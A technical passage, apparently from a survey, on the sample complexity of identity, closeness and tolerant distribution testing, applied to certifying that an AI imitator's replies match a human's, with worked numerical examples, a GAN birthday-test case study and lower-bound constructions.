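The running example therefore needs on the order of 10¹¹ human replies, all to the same prompt. A person giving one reply every second without stopping would take about 3,400 years to produce them. The certifier's records are too small by a factor of 100,000.

Each extra word in a reply multiplies n by 1,024 and the required number of samples by 32, so a twelve-word reply requires about 10²⁰ samples. Testing is still possible when replies can be any length, even though the number of possible replies is then infinite. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, choose a length beyond which the known distribution has little probability left, and apply a finite test to the shorter strings. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, want to use such a test to check a language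 model's output against a weighted automaton, a simple machine that generates strings with explicit probabilities. If the two match, we could also learn something about the model from proofs about the automaton. The number of samples needed still depends on the number of strings below the cutoff, which grows exponentially with the cutoff length.

The certifier would also want the test to pass an imitator that is nearly right. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017) show in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* that accepting small errors increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor if the errors are measured in chi-squared distance, but raises it to about n/log n if they are measured in TV.

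### When the known distribution is uneven

The cost varies widely between the worst case, a uniform M, and the easy case of an M that always gives the same reply. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, found the cost for every known distribution separately. Their test is "instance-optimal", which means that even a tester designed for one particular M can improve on it only by constant factors in the number of samples and in ε. The cost is of the order of the larger of 1/ε and

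‖M′‖₂⸝₃ / ε²

Here M′ is M's list of probabilities with two deletions: the single most likely outcome, and the rarest outcomes up to a total probability of about ε. The 2/3-norm of a list p is

‖p‖₂⸝₃ = (Σ p(a)^(2/3))^(3/2)

When all n outcomes are equally likely, the sum is n · n^(−2/3) = n^(1/3), and raising it to the power 3/2 gives a norm of √n. Any other distribution over n outcomes has a smaller norm.

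The deletions reflect two ways in which the problem can be easier than the norm suggests. If M gives a single reply most of the probability, at least half of any discrepancy must lie on the other replies. These have little probability under M, so a discrepancy there is easier to detect. For the rarest replies, suppose M gives a group of them a total probability of ε/3, and the discrepancies within the group add up to ε. The human must then give the group a probability of at least 2ε/3, which is at least twice what M gives it. The certifier can detect this with about 1/ε records by counting the replies that fall in the group.

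The test is a modification of Pearson's chi-squared test, which dates from 1900. Let X(a) be the number of times reply a occurs among the m records, so that m·M(a) is the expected number. Pearson's statistic adds up (X(a) − m·M(a))²/M(a) over all replies. The Valiants' statistic is

Σ [(X(a) − m·M(a))² − X(a)] / M(a)^(2/3)

For a rare reply, m·M(a) is close to zero, so the numerator is about X(a)² − X(a). This is 0 if the reply occurs once or not at all, and 2 if it occurs twice, so again only repeats count. Pearson's statistic, by contrast, changes even when a rare reply occurs only once, which adds a lot of noise when there are many rare replies. In a later chapter, *Instance Optimal Distribution Testing and Learning*, the Valiants point out that for n equally likely outcomes and a fixed ε, Pearson's test requires on the order of n samples instead of √n.

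The smaller exponent in the denominator also gives rare replies less weight. Suppose M gives two replies a probability of 1/4 each and spreads the other half over a huge number of rare ones, while the human gives the two common replies 1/8 and 3/8. A few dozen records are enough to detect this difference by looking only at the common replies. But Pearson's statistic can miss it even with n^(2/3) records, because the noise from the rare replies is as large as the signal.

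The reason for the 2/3 exponent is less clear. The Valiants say that thinking about the tester wrongly suggests 1/2, and thinking about the lower bound wrongly suggests 3/4. Their hardest alternative moves each probability up or down at random by an amount proportional to M(a)^(2/3). When all the probabilities are equal, this is essentially Paninski's construction.

A certifier can estimate how many human samples the test needs before collecting any. The sum in the norm has 2⁶⁰ terms, but it equals the average of M(a)^(−1/3) over replies a drawn from M, so the certifier can estimate it by sampling from the model.

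### A few common replies and many rare ones

The number of possible replies can therefore be a poor guide to how many samples a test needs. Canonne's example is the number of heads in n fair coin flips. This has n + 1 possible values, but nearly all the probability falls on about √n of them, and testing takes on the order of n^(1/4)/ε² samples. With n = 2⁶⁰ and ε = 0.1, that is about three million samples, rather than the hundred billion that the number of possible values would suggest.

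Human replies to a prompt are probably uneven in a different way, with some stock phrases and a long tail of replies that each occur very rarely. The number of samples needed then depends mostly on how much probability is in the tail. The distributions below are invented for illustration, and the figures leave out constant factors.

| How M spreads its probability over 2⁶⁰ replies | Human replies needed at ε = 0.1 |
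|---|---|
| Evenly | 10¹¹ |
| Half on 1,000 stock replies, half evenly over the rest | 5×10¹⁰ |
| In proportion to 1/rank | between 3×10⁶ and 10¹⁰ |
| 95% on 1,000 stock replies, 5% evenly over the rest | 10⁴ |

When half of the probability is in the tail, the stock replies hardly reduce the number of samples needed. The human can match M on all of them and differ only in the tail, where the problem is again testing against a uniform distribution. In general, a tail with total probability w, spread evenly over N replies, takes about w√N/ε² samples to test if w is well above ε.

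When only 5% of M's probability is in the tail, the certifier can treat all the rare replies as a single category, "other". If H is more than 0.1 from M, there are some replies to which M gives more probability than H does, by more than 0.1 in total. The rare replies can account for at most 0.05 of this excess, because M gives them at most 0.05 in total. The stock replies account for the rest, which is more than 0.05, so the certifier has to test 1,001 categories for a distance of 0.05. This takes about √1,001/0.05² ≈ 13,000 records. A million records would be enough to estimate all 1,001 frequencies directly, with an expected TV error of at most 0.016.

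In the third row, the second most common reply is half as likely as the most common one, the third is a third as likely, and so on. The theorem is imprecise here because its upper and lower bounds delete different amounts of probability from the rarest replies. This difference hardly matters for most distributions, but in this one the probabilities fall so slowly that deleting 40% of the total instead of about 1% reduces the figure from ten billion to three million.

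So a million records might be enough to certify a TV below 0.1 for a prompt with mostly stock answers, but that bound is far too weak for the 0.01-quantilizer. Lowering ε to 0.001 in the last row of the table raises the number of samples from 10⁴ to about 5×10¹³, because the rare 5% is now large enough to contain the whole discrepancy. In the earlier disaster example, the certifier needed an ε of about 10⁻⁹ to restore the guarantee. The 1/ε term alone then requires about a billion human replies, whatever the shape of M, and the uniform case requires 10²⁷. Ordinary behaviour takes few samples to check because most of it is stock phrases, but a harmful reply that the human almost never gives is in the tail.

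### The birthday test for image generators

Researchers have also counted repeats in a model's own output to judge models that report no probabilities. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, did this for generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a leading method for generating images. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these from real ones. Arora and other colleagues had already shown in theory that a generator could get close to the best possible training score while producing a limited number of different images, only slightly more than proportional to the size of the discriminator. Arora and Zhang wanted to know whether this happened in practice.

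The birthday problem gives a way to estimate how many different images a generator produces without looking through hundreds of thousands of them for duplicates. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked these by eye. If a batch of s images contains a duplicate about half the time, the generator produces roughly s² different images.

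For two GANs trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, batches of about 400 faces were enough to find duplicates. This suggests that each GAN could produce about 160,000 different faces, fewer than in the training set. A third model, ALI, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million faces. For a GAN trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, the batch size ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so the generators were not simply copying. When Arora and Zhang trained one of the face models with larger discriminators, the estimated number of faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off, much as the theory had suggested.

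ALI also learns to run the generator backwards, from an image to the numbers that produce it. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that such a model can still come close to the best training score while producing only a limited number of images, although ALI's better result had raised the hope that learning the reverse step would prevent this.

Repeats show that a model concentrates its probability, but not how many different things it can produce. Arora and Zhang point out that a generator that shows one particular image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself would probably produce a duplicate within 20 draws. They would count this as a failure of training too, but s² would greatly underestimate the number of different images the generator can produce. The test also depends on what counts as a duplicate. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation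 Measures* (2018) notes that exact duplicates are impossible when the generator's output is continuous, so Arora and Zhang had to rely on near-duplicates and human judgement. They got no clear answer for a model of bedrooms, because the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern. They also got none for an older type of generator, because its faces were too blurry to compare.

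A certifier could similarly treat paraphrases as repeats. This would reduce n and the number of human replies needed, but the test would compare only how often each group of paraphrases occurs. An imitator could pass even if its wording within each group differed greatly from the human's.

The absence of repeats is even weaker evidence. It suggests that a model's output is varied, but endlessly varied noise would contain no repeats either. Testing whether the variety matches that of real faces requires comparing the generator's samples with real ones, and if the model doesn't provide probabilities, the tester has only samples from each distribution.

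## Testing when both human and imitator can only be sampled

For many imitators, a certifier can't obtain the probability of a reply. A company may offer its model through an interface that returns only text. If a model writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, the probability of a reply is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and nobody can compute that sum directly. Kumar, Pote and Scarlett (2026), in *Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, describe the general case, in which we can simulate data from a model but not evaluate its likelihood. The certifier then has only samples from both the human and the imitator, so the problem is closeness testing.

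Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, determined its cost. Up to a constant factor, the number of samples needed from each side is

max( n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √n/ε² )

The second term is the number of samples that identity testing needs. Closeness testing needs at least as many, because knowing M can only make the problem easier. The first term arises because M is unknown, and it is the larger of the two when ε is above about n^(−1/4).

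In the running example, n^(2/3) is 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1×10¹² and 1/ε^(4/3) is about 21.5, so the certifier needs about 2×10¹³ replies from the imitator and as many from the human. At one reply per second, the human would take about 750,000 years, compared with 3,400 years when M is known. When ε is below about 3×10⁻⁵, testing takes about the same number of samples whether or not M is known. At the ε of 10⁻⁹ that the 0.01-quantilizer would need, both problems take about 10²⁷ samples.

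### How common replies hide the rare ones

Batu and colleagues devised the hard case behind the first term, and Chan and colleagues adapted it to small ε. The human and the imitator give the same probabilities, totalling 1 − ε, to a set of fairly common replies. Each spreads the remaining ε evenly over n/4 rare replies. Their sets of rare replies are either identical, so H equals M, or have no replies in common, so TV is exactly ε. In the running example there are about 2×10¹³ common replies with a probability of 4×10⁻¹⁴ each, and 3×10¹⁷ rare ones with a probability of 3.5×10⁻¹⁹ each.

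A rare reply can turn up in both samples only if H equals M. With 10¹² replies from each side, the certifier can expect about 35,000 such matches if H equals M and none otherwise. But the common replies produce about 38 billion matches in either case, and that number varies by chance by about 200,000, which is enough to hide the matches from rare replies. The certifier can't set the common replies aside, because most of the common replies in the samples appear only once or twice, just like the rare ones.

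This case would be easy if M's probabilities were available. When the rare replies don't overlap, the imitator gives zero probability to a tenth of what the human says, so a tester with eleven human records would detect the difference with probability 69%.

The common replies hide the signal best when their probability is about 1/m, where m is the number of samples from each side. If they were much more common, each would appear many times and the certifier could recognize it. If they were much rarer, they would produce fewer accidental matches. At 1/m, they produce about m matches, with a random variation of about √m. The rare replies produce about ε²m²/n matches if H equals M. The signal reaches the size of the noise when

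ε²m²/n ≈ √m, which gives m ≈ n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3)

Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, show how special this case is. Their tester uses the samples it has drawn to determine how many more it needs. If the common replies in the running example had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ each, it would need only about 10¹¹ samples from each side, leaving out logarithmic factors. It would need about the same number for a distribution that is even over all 2⁶⁰ replies, as the running example assumes. An even distribution is the hardest to test against only when M is known. The figure of 2×10¹³ applies when the certifier can't rule out the awkward mixture in advance.

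### From an intuition to a proof

Batu and colleagues claimed a lower bound of order n^(2/3) in their 2000 conference paper, but the proof had gaps. Warren Smith, one of the five authors, believed this at the time and wanted to substitute his own proofs. According to his footnote in the 2010 version, his co-authors outvoted him four to one.

Later work kept much of the original approach. Batu and colleagues first observed that the names of the replies can't help a tester, because TV stays the same if we rename the replies at random. All the useful information is in the "fingerprint", which lists how many different replies occurred i times in one sample and j times in the other, for every i and j. They also drew the sample sizes from a Poisson distribution. This changes the sizes very little and makes the counts of different replies independent, which simplifies the calculations.

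The remaining step was to prove that the fingerprint looks nearly the same whether or not the rare replies overlap. The comparison above, between matches and their random variation, covers only one entry of the fingerprint. A tester sees all the entries at once, and small differences in many of them might be detectable together.

Paul Valiant supplied the missing theorem in 2008. It uses the moments of a pair of distributions, which for m samples from each side are

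μ(r, s) = m^(r+s) · Σ H(a)^r · M(a)^s

When every reply is rare, μ(r, s) is proportional to the expected number of replies that occur r times in the human sample and s times in the imitator's. The theorem applies if no reply has a probability above 1/(1000m). For each r and s with r + s at least 2, we divide the difference between the two cases' moments by roughly the square root of the larger moment, which is about the size of the random variation in that count. If the sum of these ratios is small enough, no tester can distinguish the two cases with probability 13/24, let alone 2/3. We can therefore check each entry separately and add up the results, without working out how the entries depend on each other. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (2025) calls the result the "wishful thinking lemma" and uses it for testers that must usually reach the same verdict when rerun on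 fresh samples.

Chan and colleagues apply the theorem to the hard case. Moments that involve only one of the two samples are the same whether or not the rare replies overlap, because moving the rare probability to other replies doesn't change how often replies repeat within a sample. The largest ratio comes from replies that occur once on each side. If the certifier has a fraction c of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) samples, this ratio is about 4c, and the others shrink quickly as r and s increase. With 10¹² replies from each side, c is about 0.04 and the ratio is about 0.17, consistent with the 35,000 matches against a variation of 200,000. The construction works only when ε is at least about 2.8·n^(−1/4). For smaller ε, the lower bound comes from Paninski's result on uniformity testing.

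### A test that matches the bound

Batu and colleagues' own test estimates the frequencies of the common replies directly and counts matches among the rest. It takes on the order of n^(2/3)·log n/ε^(8/3) samples. Chan and colleagues replace both steps with a single sum over the replies that occur in either sample:

Z = Σ [(X − Y)² − X − Y] / (X + Y)

Here X is the number of times a reply occurs in the human sample and Y the number of times it occurs in the imitator's. The tester accepts if Z is at most C√m, for a suitable constant C.

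We can work through the sum by hand using a small example from Batu and colleagues. Suppose the human's sample is 5, 7, 3, 3, 4 and the imitator's is 2, 4, 3, 2, 6, where each number stands for a reply.

| Reply | Human count, X | Imitator count, Y | Contribution to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | (4 − 2)/2 = 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | (0 − 2)/2 = −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)/1 = 0 |
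| 6 | 0 | 1 | (1 − 1)/1 = 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)/1 = 0 |

Z is −2/3, so the tester accepts. A reply that occurs only once adds nothing to Z. One that occurs twice adds 1 if both occurrences are on the same side and subtracts 1 if they are on opposite sides.

If H equals M, these contributions average zero. Suppose a reply occurs j times in the two samples together. Each occurrence is equally likely to be the human's or the imitator's, independently of the others. The average of (X − Y)² is then j, and the numerator subtracts X + Y, which is also j, so the numerator averages zero. For j = 3, all three occurrences come from the same side a quarter of the time, and the contribution is 2. Otherwise they split two to one, and the contribution is −⅔. The average is ¼·2 − ¾·⅔ = 0. This holds for both common and rare replies, so the tester doesn't need to know which replies are common.

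If the human and the imitator give the reply different probabilities, its average contribution is

(j − 1) · [(H(a) − M(a)) / (H(a) + M(a))]²

which is never negative, so the differences add up. Chan and colleagues prove that when TV is at least ε and m is much smaller than n, the mean of Z is at least about ε²m²/n. When H equals M, its standard deviation is at most √(2m). These are the same two quantities, up to constants, that balance in the hard case, which is why the test matches the lower bound. With 2.4×10¹³ replies from each side in the running example, the mean is only guaranteed to reach about 5 million, against a standard deviation of up to 7 million, so a reliable test would need several times as many.

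### Cheap imitator samples and costly human ones

In practice, a certifier can collect far more imitator replies than human ones. Let m₁ be the number of imitator replies. Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, show that the number of human replies needed is then of the order of

max( n/(√m₁·ε²), √n/ε² )

Collecting a hundred times as many imitator replies therefore reduces the number of human replies needed by a factor of ten, until m₁ reaches n. Beyond that, more imitator replies don't reduce the number further, because it is already √n/ε², which is what the test would need even if M were completely known.

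Diakonikolas and Kane's proof explains why the extra replies help. Their tester divides replies into slots, as Goldreich's does when M is known, but uses the m₁ imitator replies to estimate which replies are common. Every possible reply gets one slot, plus another for each time it appeared among the m₁. Suppose M gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and four draws produce three "yes" and one "no". The replies then get 4, 2 and 1 slots. Sorting further replies from both sides into these slots leaves TV unchanged but reduces the chance that two imitator replies match from 0.54 to about 0.15, so accidental matches are less likely to hide a real difference. After m₁ draws, the chance of a match is on average at most about 1/m₁, and comparing the slots takes about n/(√m₁·ε²) replies from each side. If replies from both sides are equally easy to get, it is best to set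 m₁ equal to this number, which gives n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) again.

Bhattacharya and Valiant proved the formula when m₁ is at least n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and ε is above n^(−1/12), which is about 0.03 in the running example. Diakonikolas and Kane removed the condition on ε. The condition on m₁ ensures that the imitator's sample is the larger one. If it is smaller, the two samples swap roles in the formula and the required number of human samples becomes n²/(m₁²·ε⁴), provided that m₁ is still at least √n/ε². Kumar and colleagues combine the two cases by requiring that the smaller sample be at least √n/ε² and that its square times the larger sample be at least n²/ε⁴.

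| Imitator replies in the running example | Human replies needed |
|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |
| 2×10¹³ | 2×10¹³ |
| 10¹⁵ | 4×10¹² |
| 10¹⁷ | 4×10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁸ or more | 10¹¹ |

An imitator that produced a million replies per second would need about 37,000 years to supply the number in the last row. Even then, the certifier's million human replies would be too few by a factor of 100,000. A million would be enough for two-word replies, where n is about a million and the formula gives about 200,000 replies from each side. For three-word replies, the minimum is already about three million human replies, however many the imitator produces.

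These are worst-case figures, and real text can be much easier to tell apart. Bhattacharya and Valiant tried their version of Z, which adjusts for unequal sample sizes, on the words that follow a given word in Google's collection of digitized books. They compared 1,000 occurrences of one word with between 50 and 1,000 occurrences of the same word or another. The statistic clearly separated same-word pairs from pairs of similar words, such as "wolf" and "fox".

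Computing TV between the observed frequencies didn't work nearly as well, because two small samples from the same distribution already look far apart. One comparison used only the 100 most common word pairs beginning with "fox". Over much of the range of sample sizes, the observed TV between "wolf" and this restricted "fox" was no larger than between two samples for "wolf", although Z easily distinguished the two. A certifier could likewise use Z to catch a poor imitator from few human replies. Accepting an imitator on such small samples wouldn't guarantee that it is close to the human, because this might be a case like the one with hidden rare replies.

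The certifier also needs fewer human replies if it has two imitators, at least ε apart in TV, and knows that one of them is an exact copy of the human. Kumar and colleagues determine how many samples it takes to decide which one. In the running example, with 10¹⁸ replies from one imitator and 10¹⁶ from the other, about a million human replies would be enough, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The tester only has to decide which of two candidates the human resembles more, while a closeness tester has to detect any departure from M. But a certifier rarely has reason to assume that either imitator is exact, and if neither is, the guarantee doesn't apply.

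### Lowering the chance of error

A tester may be wrong up to a third of the time, which is far too often for a certificate that covers many prompts. Suppose a certifier tests a million prompts and wants at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of any wrong verdict. An error probability of δ = 10⁻⁹ per prompt is enough. The certifier can reach this by repeating the test on each prompt and taking the majority verdict, which takes about 300 repetitions per prompt if each test is wrong a third of the time.

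Diakonikolas and colleagues found in 2020 that a better test needs a much smaller increase. With L = log(1/δ), the number of samples needed from each side is of the order of

n^(2/3)·L^(1/3)/ε^(4/3) + (√n·L^(1/2) + L)/ε²

and no tester can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The first term dominates in the running example, and it grows only with the cube root of L. Going from δ = 1/3 to δ = 10⁻⁹ therefore takes about 2.7 times as many samples. If the certifier already has 10¹⁸ imitator replies, the human requirement grows with the square root of L instead, from about 10¹¹ to 5×10¹¹.

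Their test draws two samples from each side. If X and X′ are a reply's counts in the two human samples, and Y and Y′ its counts in the two imitator samples, the statistic is the sum over all replies of

|X − Y| + |X′ − Y′| − |X − X′| − |Y − Y′|

The first two terms compare the human with the imitator, and the last two subtract the differences that chance produces between samples from the same source. If H equals M, the mean is zero. Changing one record changes the total by at most a small fixed amount, so large deviations from the mean are exponentially rare. Diakonikolas and colleagues suspect that Chan and colleagues' Z would work equally well, but they found the new statistic easier to analyse.

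Canonne and Sun (2022) gave a simpler proof that the new test works, with explicit constants. For the running example, their inequalities guarantee that the test succeeds at δ = 1/3 with a few times 10¹⁵ replies from each side, roughly a hundred times the estimate that ignores constants. They didn't try to minimize the constants, so the true requirement may be much lower.

In *Entropy Equivalence Testing*, Canonne, Scarlett and colleagues (2026) note that closeness testing often takes prohibitively many samples even with the best possible testers. They suggest either assuming some structure in the distributions or settling for a weaker guarantee than one in TV. Their own weaker guarantee uses entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution's outcomes are. The tester must accept when the distributions are equal, but it need only reject when their entropies differ by at least ε. An imitator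 could therefore pass by being as varied as the human while saying entirely different things. Even this weaker guarantee saves many samples only when ε is below about n^(−1/4). At ε = 0.1, the running example would still take on the order of 10¹³ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

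## Testing an imitator that is close but not identical

Every trained imitator differs from the person at least slightly, and the guarantees so far don't cover small differences. Whether a test accepts such an imitator depends less on the size of the error than on how the error is spread. With 1.07×10¹¹ human replies, the match-counting test rejects above 5,150 matching pairs, and the expected count is 5,000 if H equals M. If the human's distribution is tilted as in Paninski's construction, but only to a TV of 0.01, the expected count is 5,002 and the test accepts about 98% of the time. If the human instead matches M except for one favourite reply, which has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the TV is ten million times smaller. But that reply occurs about 107 times in the sample and adds about 5,800 matching pairs, so the test almost always rejects.

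Particle physicists have a similar problem when they test collider data against the Standard Model, because its predictions come from simulators that rely on approximations. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) points out that rejecting such a model shows only that it disagrees with the data, which is not necessarily a discovery. The paper recommends tolerant testing, which aims to accept a model within distance ε₁ of the truth and reject one farther away than ε₂. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number of samples grows with n/log n instead of √n. In the running example, √n is about 10⁹ and n/log n is about 3×10¹⁶.

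### Two people with the same rate of repeats

An example shows why testing with tolerance takes so many samples. Suppose there are 50 possible replies and M gives each a probability of 2%. One person gives a favourite reply 16% of the time and each of the other 49 about 1.7% of the time. Another person uses only 25 of the replies, each 4% of the time. The certifier doesn't know which reply is the favourite or which 25 replies the second person uses.

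| | One favourite | Half the replies | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV from M | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance that two records match | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Chance that three records all match | 0.43% | 0.16% | 0.04% |

An ordinary tester can reject both people by counting matching pairs, because both produce twice as many as M. A tolerant tester with ε₁ = 0.14 and ε₂ = 0.5 has to accept the first person and reject the second. Since both people produce matching pairs equally often, it has to look at matching triples, which are much rarer.

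The same pattern works for any n. For the first person, 2% of the replies have probability 8/n each and the rest have 6/(7n) each. For the second, half the replies have probability 2/n each and the other half have probability 0. Matching pairs appear once there are about √n records, but matching triples appear only once there are about n^(2/3), which is 10¹² in the running example.

The two people are hard to tell apart because their first two moments match. If we pick one of the n replies at random and multiply its probability by n, the result averages 1 for both people, and its square averages 2. Its cube averages 10.9 for the first person and 4 for the second. The average of the k-th power determines how often k records all match, so each additional matching moment makes one more kind of repeat useless to the tester. If the first L moments match, the tester has to wait for some reply to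 occur L + 1 times, which takes about n^(L/(L+1)) records. With nine matching moments, that is about 2×10¹⁶ records.

### Building the hard case from a polynomial

Canonne (2026), in *A short note on (distribution) testing lower bounds via polynomials*, gives a recipe for such pairs. It uses the roots of a polynomial P, all distinct, as the probabilities of replies. Roots where P is rising go to one person, and roots where P is falling go to the other. For each person, the share of replies that have a given probability is inversely proportional to the steepness of P at that root. If P has d roots, the first d − 2 moments agree.

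The example above uses the roots 0, 6/7, 2 and 8, in units of 1/n. The slopes of P at these roots are about −13.7, 7, −13.7 and 343. The first person gets 6/7 and 8, with weights in the ratio 49 to 1, and the second gets 0 and 2, with equal weights. Because there are four roots, two moments match between the two people.

To get a stronger bound, Canonne starts with three roots, at 1/(2n), 1/n and 3/(2n). These alone give one person who matches M exactly and another who has Paninski's tilt, with half the replies 50% too common and half 50% too rare. He then multiplies the polynomial with these roots by a Chebyshev polynomial, which has many roots and is steep at them, so the extra roots get very little weight. The first person stays close to M and the second stays far from it, but many more of their moments agree.

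Only a limited number of moments can be matched this way, because matching L of them requires a few replies with probabilities as high as about L²/n, and these replies repeat sooner than the rest. The best compromise is to match about log n moments (about 42 in the running example), and the tester then needs about n/log n records.

The bound is older than this recipe. Valiant and Valiant (2010), in *A CLT and tight lower bounds for estimating entropy*, constructed two distributions, one nearly uniform over n outcomes and the other nearly uniform over n/2. The first has a TV distance close to 0 from uniform over all n outcomes, and the second has a distance close to 1/2. They chose the probabilities so that both distributions give nearly the same expected fingerprint. For a single set of draws, the fingerprint is the number of outcomes that occur once, the number that occur twice, and so on.

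Even when the expected fingerprints match, a tester might still use the way the counts vary together. To rule this out, Valiant and Valiant proved a new central limit theorem, showing that the whole fingerprint follows almost a rounded normal distribution. A normal distribution depends only on its means and covariances, and they showed that the covariances nearly agree whenever the means do. Their companion paper, *Estimating the Unseen*, gave an estimator for entropy and the number of possible outcomes that needs about n/log n samples. Estimating TV to within a constant takes about the same number, so the bound for tolerant testing is tight when ε₁ and ε₂ are fixed.

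This argument depends on allowing the human to differ slightly from M. If the certifier only had to distinguish an exact copy of M from a person who uses half the replies, a few times √n records would be enough, because that person repeats replies twice as often. But a person who is only close to M can have a few common replies that make them repeat as often as the person who uses half the replies.

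### The price of tolerance

Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, determined the cost for every ε₁ and ε₂. When M is known, and with ρ = ε₁/ε₂², the tester needs at least on the order of

√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) · max(ρ, ρ²)

human replies. Their test achieves this with n in place of n/log n, as long as ε₁ is at most some constant fraction of ε₂. For closeness testing, the first term becomes the cost of an ordinary closeness test, and the second term stays the same. They measure distance in ℓ1, but changing to TV affects only the constants.

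With ε₂ = 0.1, the lower bound in the running example is:

| TV to accept, ε₁ | Human replies, M known | Replies from each side, M sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹¹ | 2×10¹³ |
| 4×10⁻⁸ | 2×10¹¹ | 2×10¹³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3×10¹² | 3×10¹³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3×10¹⁴ | 3×10¹⁴ |
| 0.01 | 3×10¹⁶ | 3×10¹⁶ |
| 0.05 | 7×10¹⁷ | 7×10¹⁷ |

When M is known, tolerance accounts for most of the samples needed once ε₁ exceeds about log n/√n, or 4×10⁻⁸. No realistic imitator of open-ended text is that accurate. Accepting an imitator with a TV of 0.05 takes more than half as many human replies as there are possible replies. At one reply per second, collecting them would take about 22 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. Knowing M's probabilities no longer helps much, since both columns are the same from ε₁ = 10⁻⁴ onwards.

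Each extra word in a reply multiplies the number of records needed by almost 1,024 for a tolerant test, compared with 32 for an ordinary identity test. With a million records, the certifier could run an ordinary identity test on two-word replies, which takes about 100,000. A tolerant test with ε₁ = 0.05 takes at least about two million records for two-word replies, but only a few thousand for single words.

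### Why the cost depends on ε₁/ε₂²

The number of samples needed depends on more than the ratio ε₁/ε₂. The square appears because repeats depend on the squared differences between H and M, and two distributions that are close overall can differ more on individual outcomes than two that are far apart.

The distant human who is hardest to detect spreads the discrepancy ε₂ over all n replies. The probability of each reply then differs by about ε₂/n, and with m records the squared differences add up to a signal of about m²·n·(ε₂/n)² = m²ε₂²/n. A close human can instead concentrate the whole discrepancy ε₁ on a few favourite replies.

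Canonne and colleagues limit the effect of favourites by dividing each reply's contribution by the number of times it occurs in a separate batch of samples. In the opening example, this reduces the favourite reply's contribution from about 11,400 to about 106. A human tilted to a TV of 0.1 contributes 400, so the test can now tell the two apart.

The division doesn't help against favourites with a probability of about 1/m. Each of these occurs only about once, so the tester can't recognize it as a favourite. There are about ε₁m of them, and each contributes about 1, for a total of about ε₁m. The distant human's signal exceeds this when

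m²ε₂²/n > ε₁m, which gives m > n·ε₁/ε₂²

Once m exceeds n, the tester sees most replies several times and can recognize smaller differences. The troublesome differences are now about the size of the random error in a reply's observed frequency, roughly 1/√(mn). The close human can have ε₁√(mn) of them, each contributing about m/n, totalling ε₁m^(3/2)/√n. m²ε₂²/n exceeds this total when m > n·(ε₁/ε₂²)², which is the other case in the formula.

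The certifier can run the test without knowing ε₁. For a given ε₂, the test becomes more tolerant as the certifier collects more records. It is also slightly more tolerant than earlier tests, even without extra records. With about √n/ε₂² records, earlier tests could accept a TV of up to ε₂/√n, which is 10⁻¹⁰ in the running example. The new test can accept up to the smaller of 1/√n and ε₂/n^(1/4), or about 10⁻⁹.

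Kania and colleagues found that squares have the same weakness in a simpler setting, where the tester observes d unknown quantities with equal random noise and must decide whether all of them are near zero. Adding up the squares of the observations works as well as adding up their absolute values if the tester should accept only when every quantity is exactly zero. But the test based on absolute values can tolerate a total error d^(1/4) times as large with no loss of power, which is a factor of ten for 10,000 quantities.

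The 0.01-quantilizer needs an ε₂ of about 10⁻⁹. At that ε₂, a test that accepts imitators with errors up to ε₂/2 needs at least 7×10³³ human replies, compared with 10²⁷ for an ordinary test.

### Tolerant testing against learning the whole distribution

Instead of testing, a certifier could estimate H directly by recording how often each reply occurs. The TV error of this estimate is at most about ½·√(n/m), so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of n/ε² records. The certifier can then compute the estimate's distance to M and accept if it is below a cutoff between ε₁ and ε₂.

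*New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives a tolerant identity tester with this kind of sample requirement. It takes on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, where δ is the error probability and ε is the gap between the two distances in ℓ1. Separating a TV of 0.05 from 0.1 means an ℓ1 gap of 0.1, so the running example takes about 10²⁰ human replies. Reducing the error probability to one in a billion adds only 21 to n, which makes no practical difference.

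The lower bound for tolerant testing was 7×10¹⁷ samples, about 170 times fewer than learning requires. Most of this difference comes from the factor log n ≈ 42, and the rest is a constant factor. Tolerant testing saves little compared with an ordinary test, which needs 10¹¹ samples, a billion times fewer than learning.

*Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) limits how many more samples a tolerant test can need when renaming the outcomes doesn't affect whether a distribution has the property being tested. If an ordinary test for such a property takes Λ samples, a tolerant test takes at most Λ², up to logarithmic factors. Uniformity is one such property. An ordinary test for it takes about √n samples and a tolerant test takes about n/log n, which is close to the limit of roughly n.

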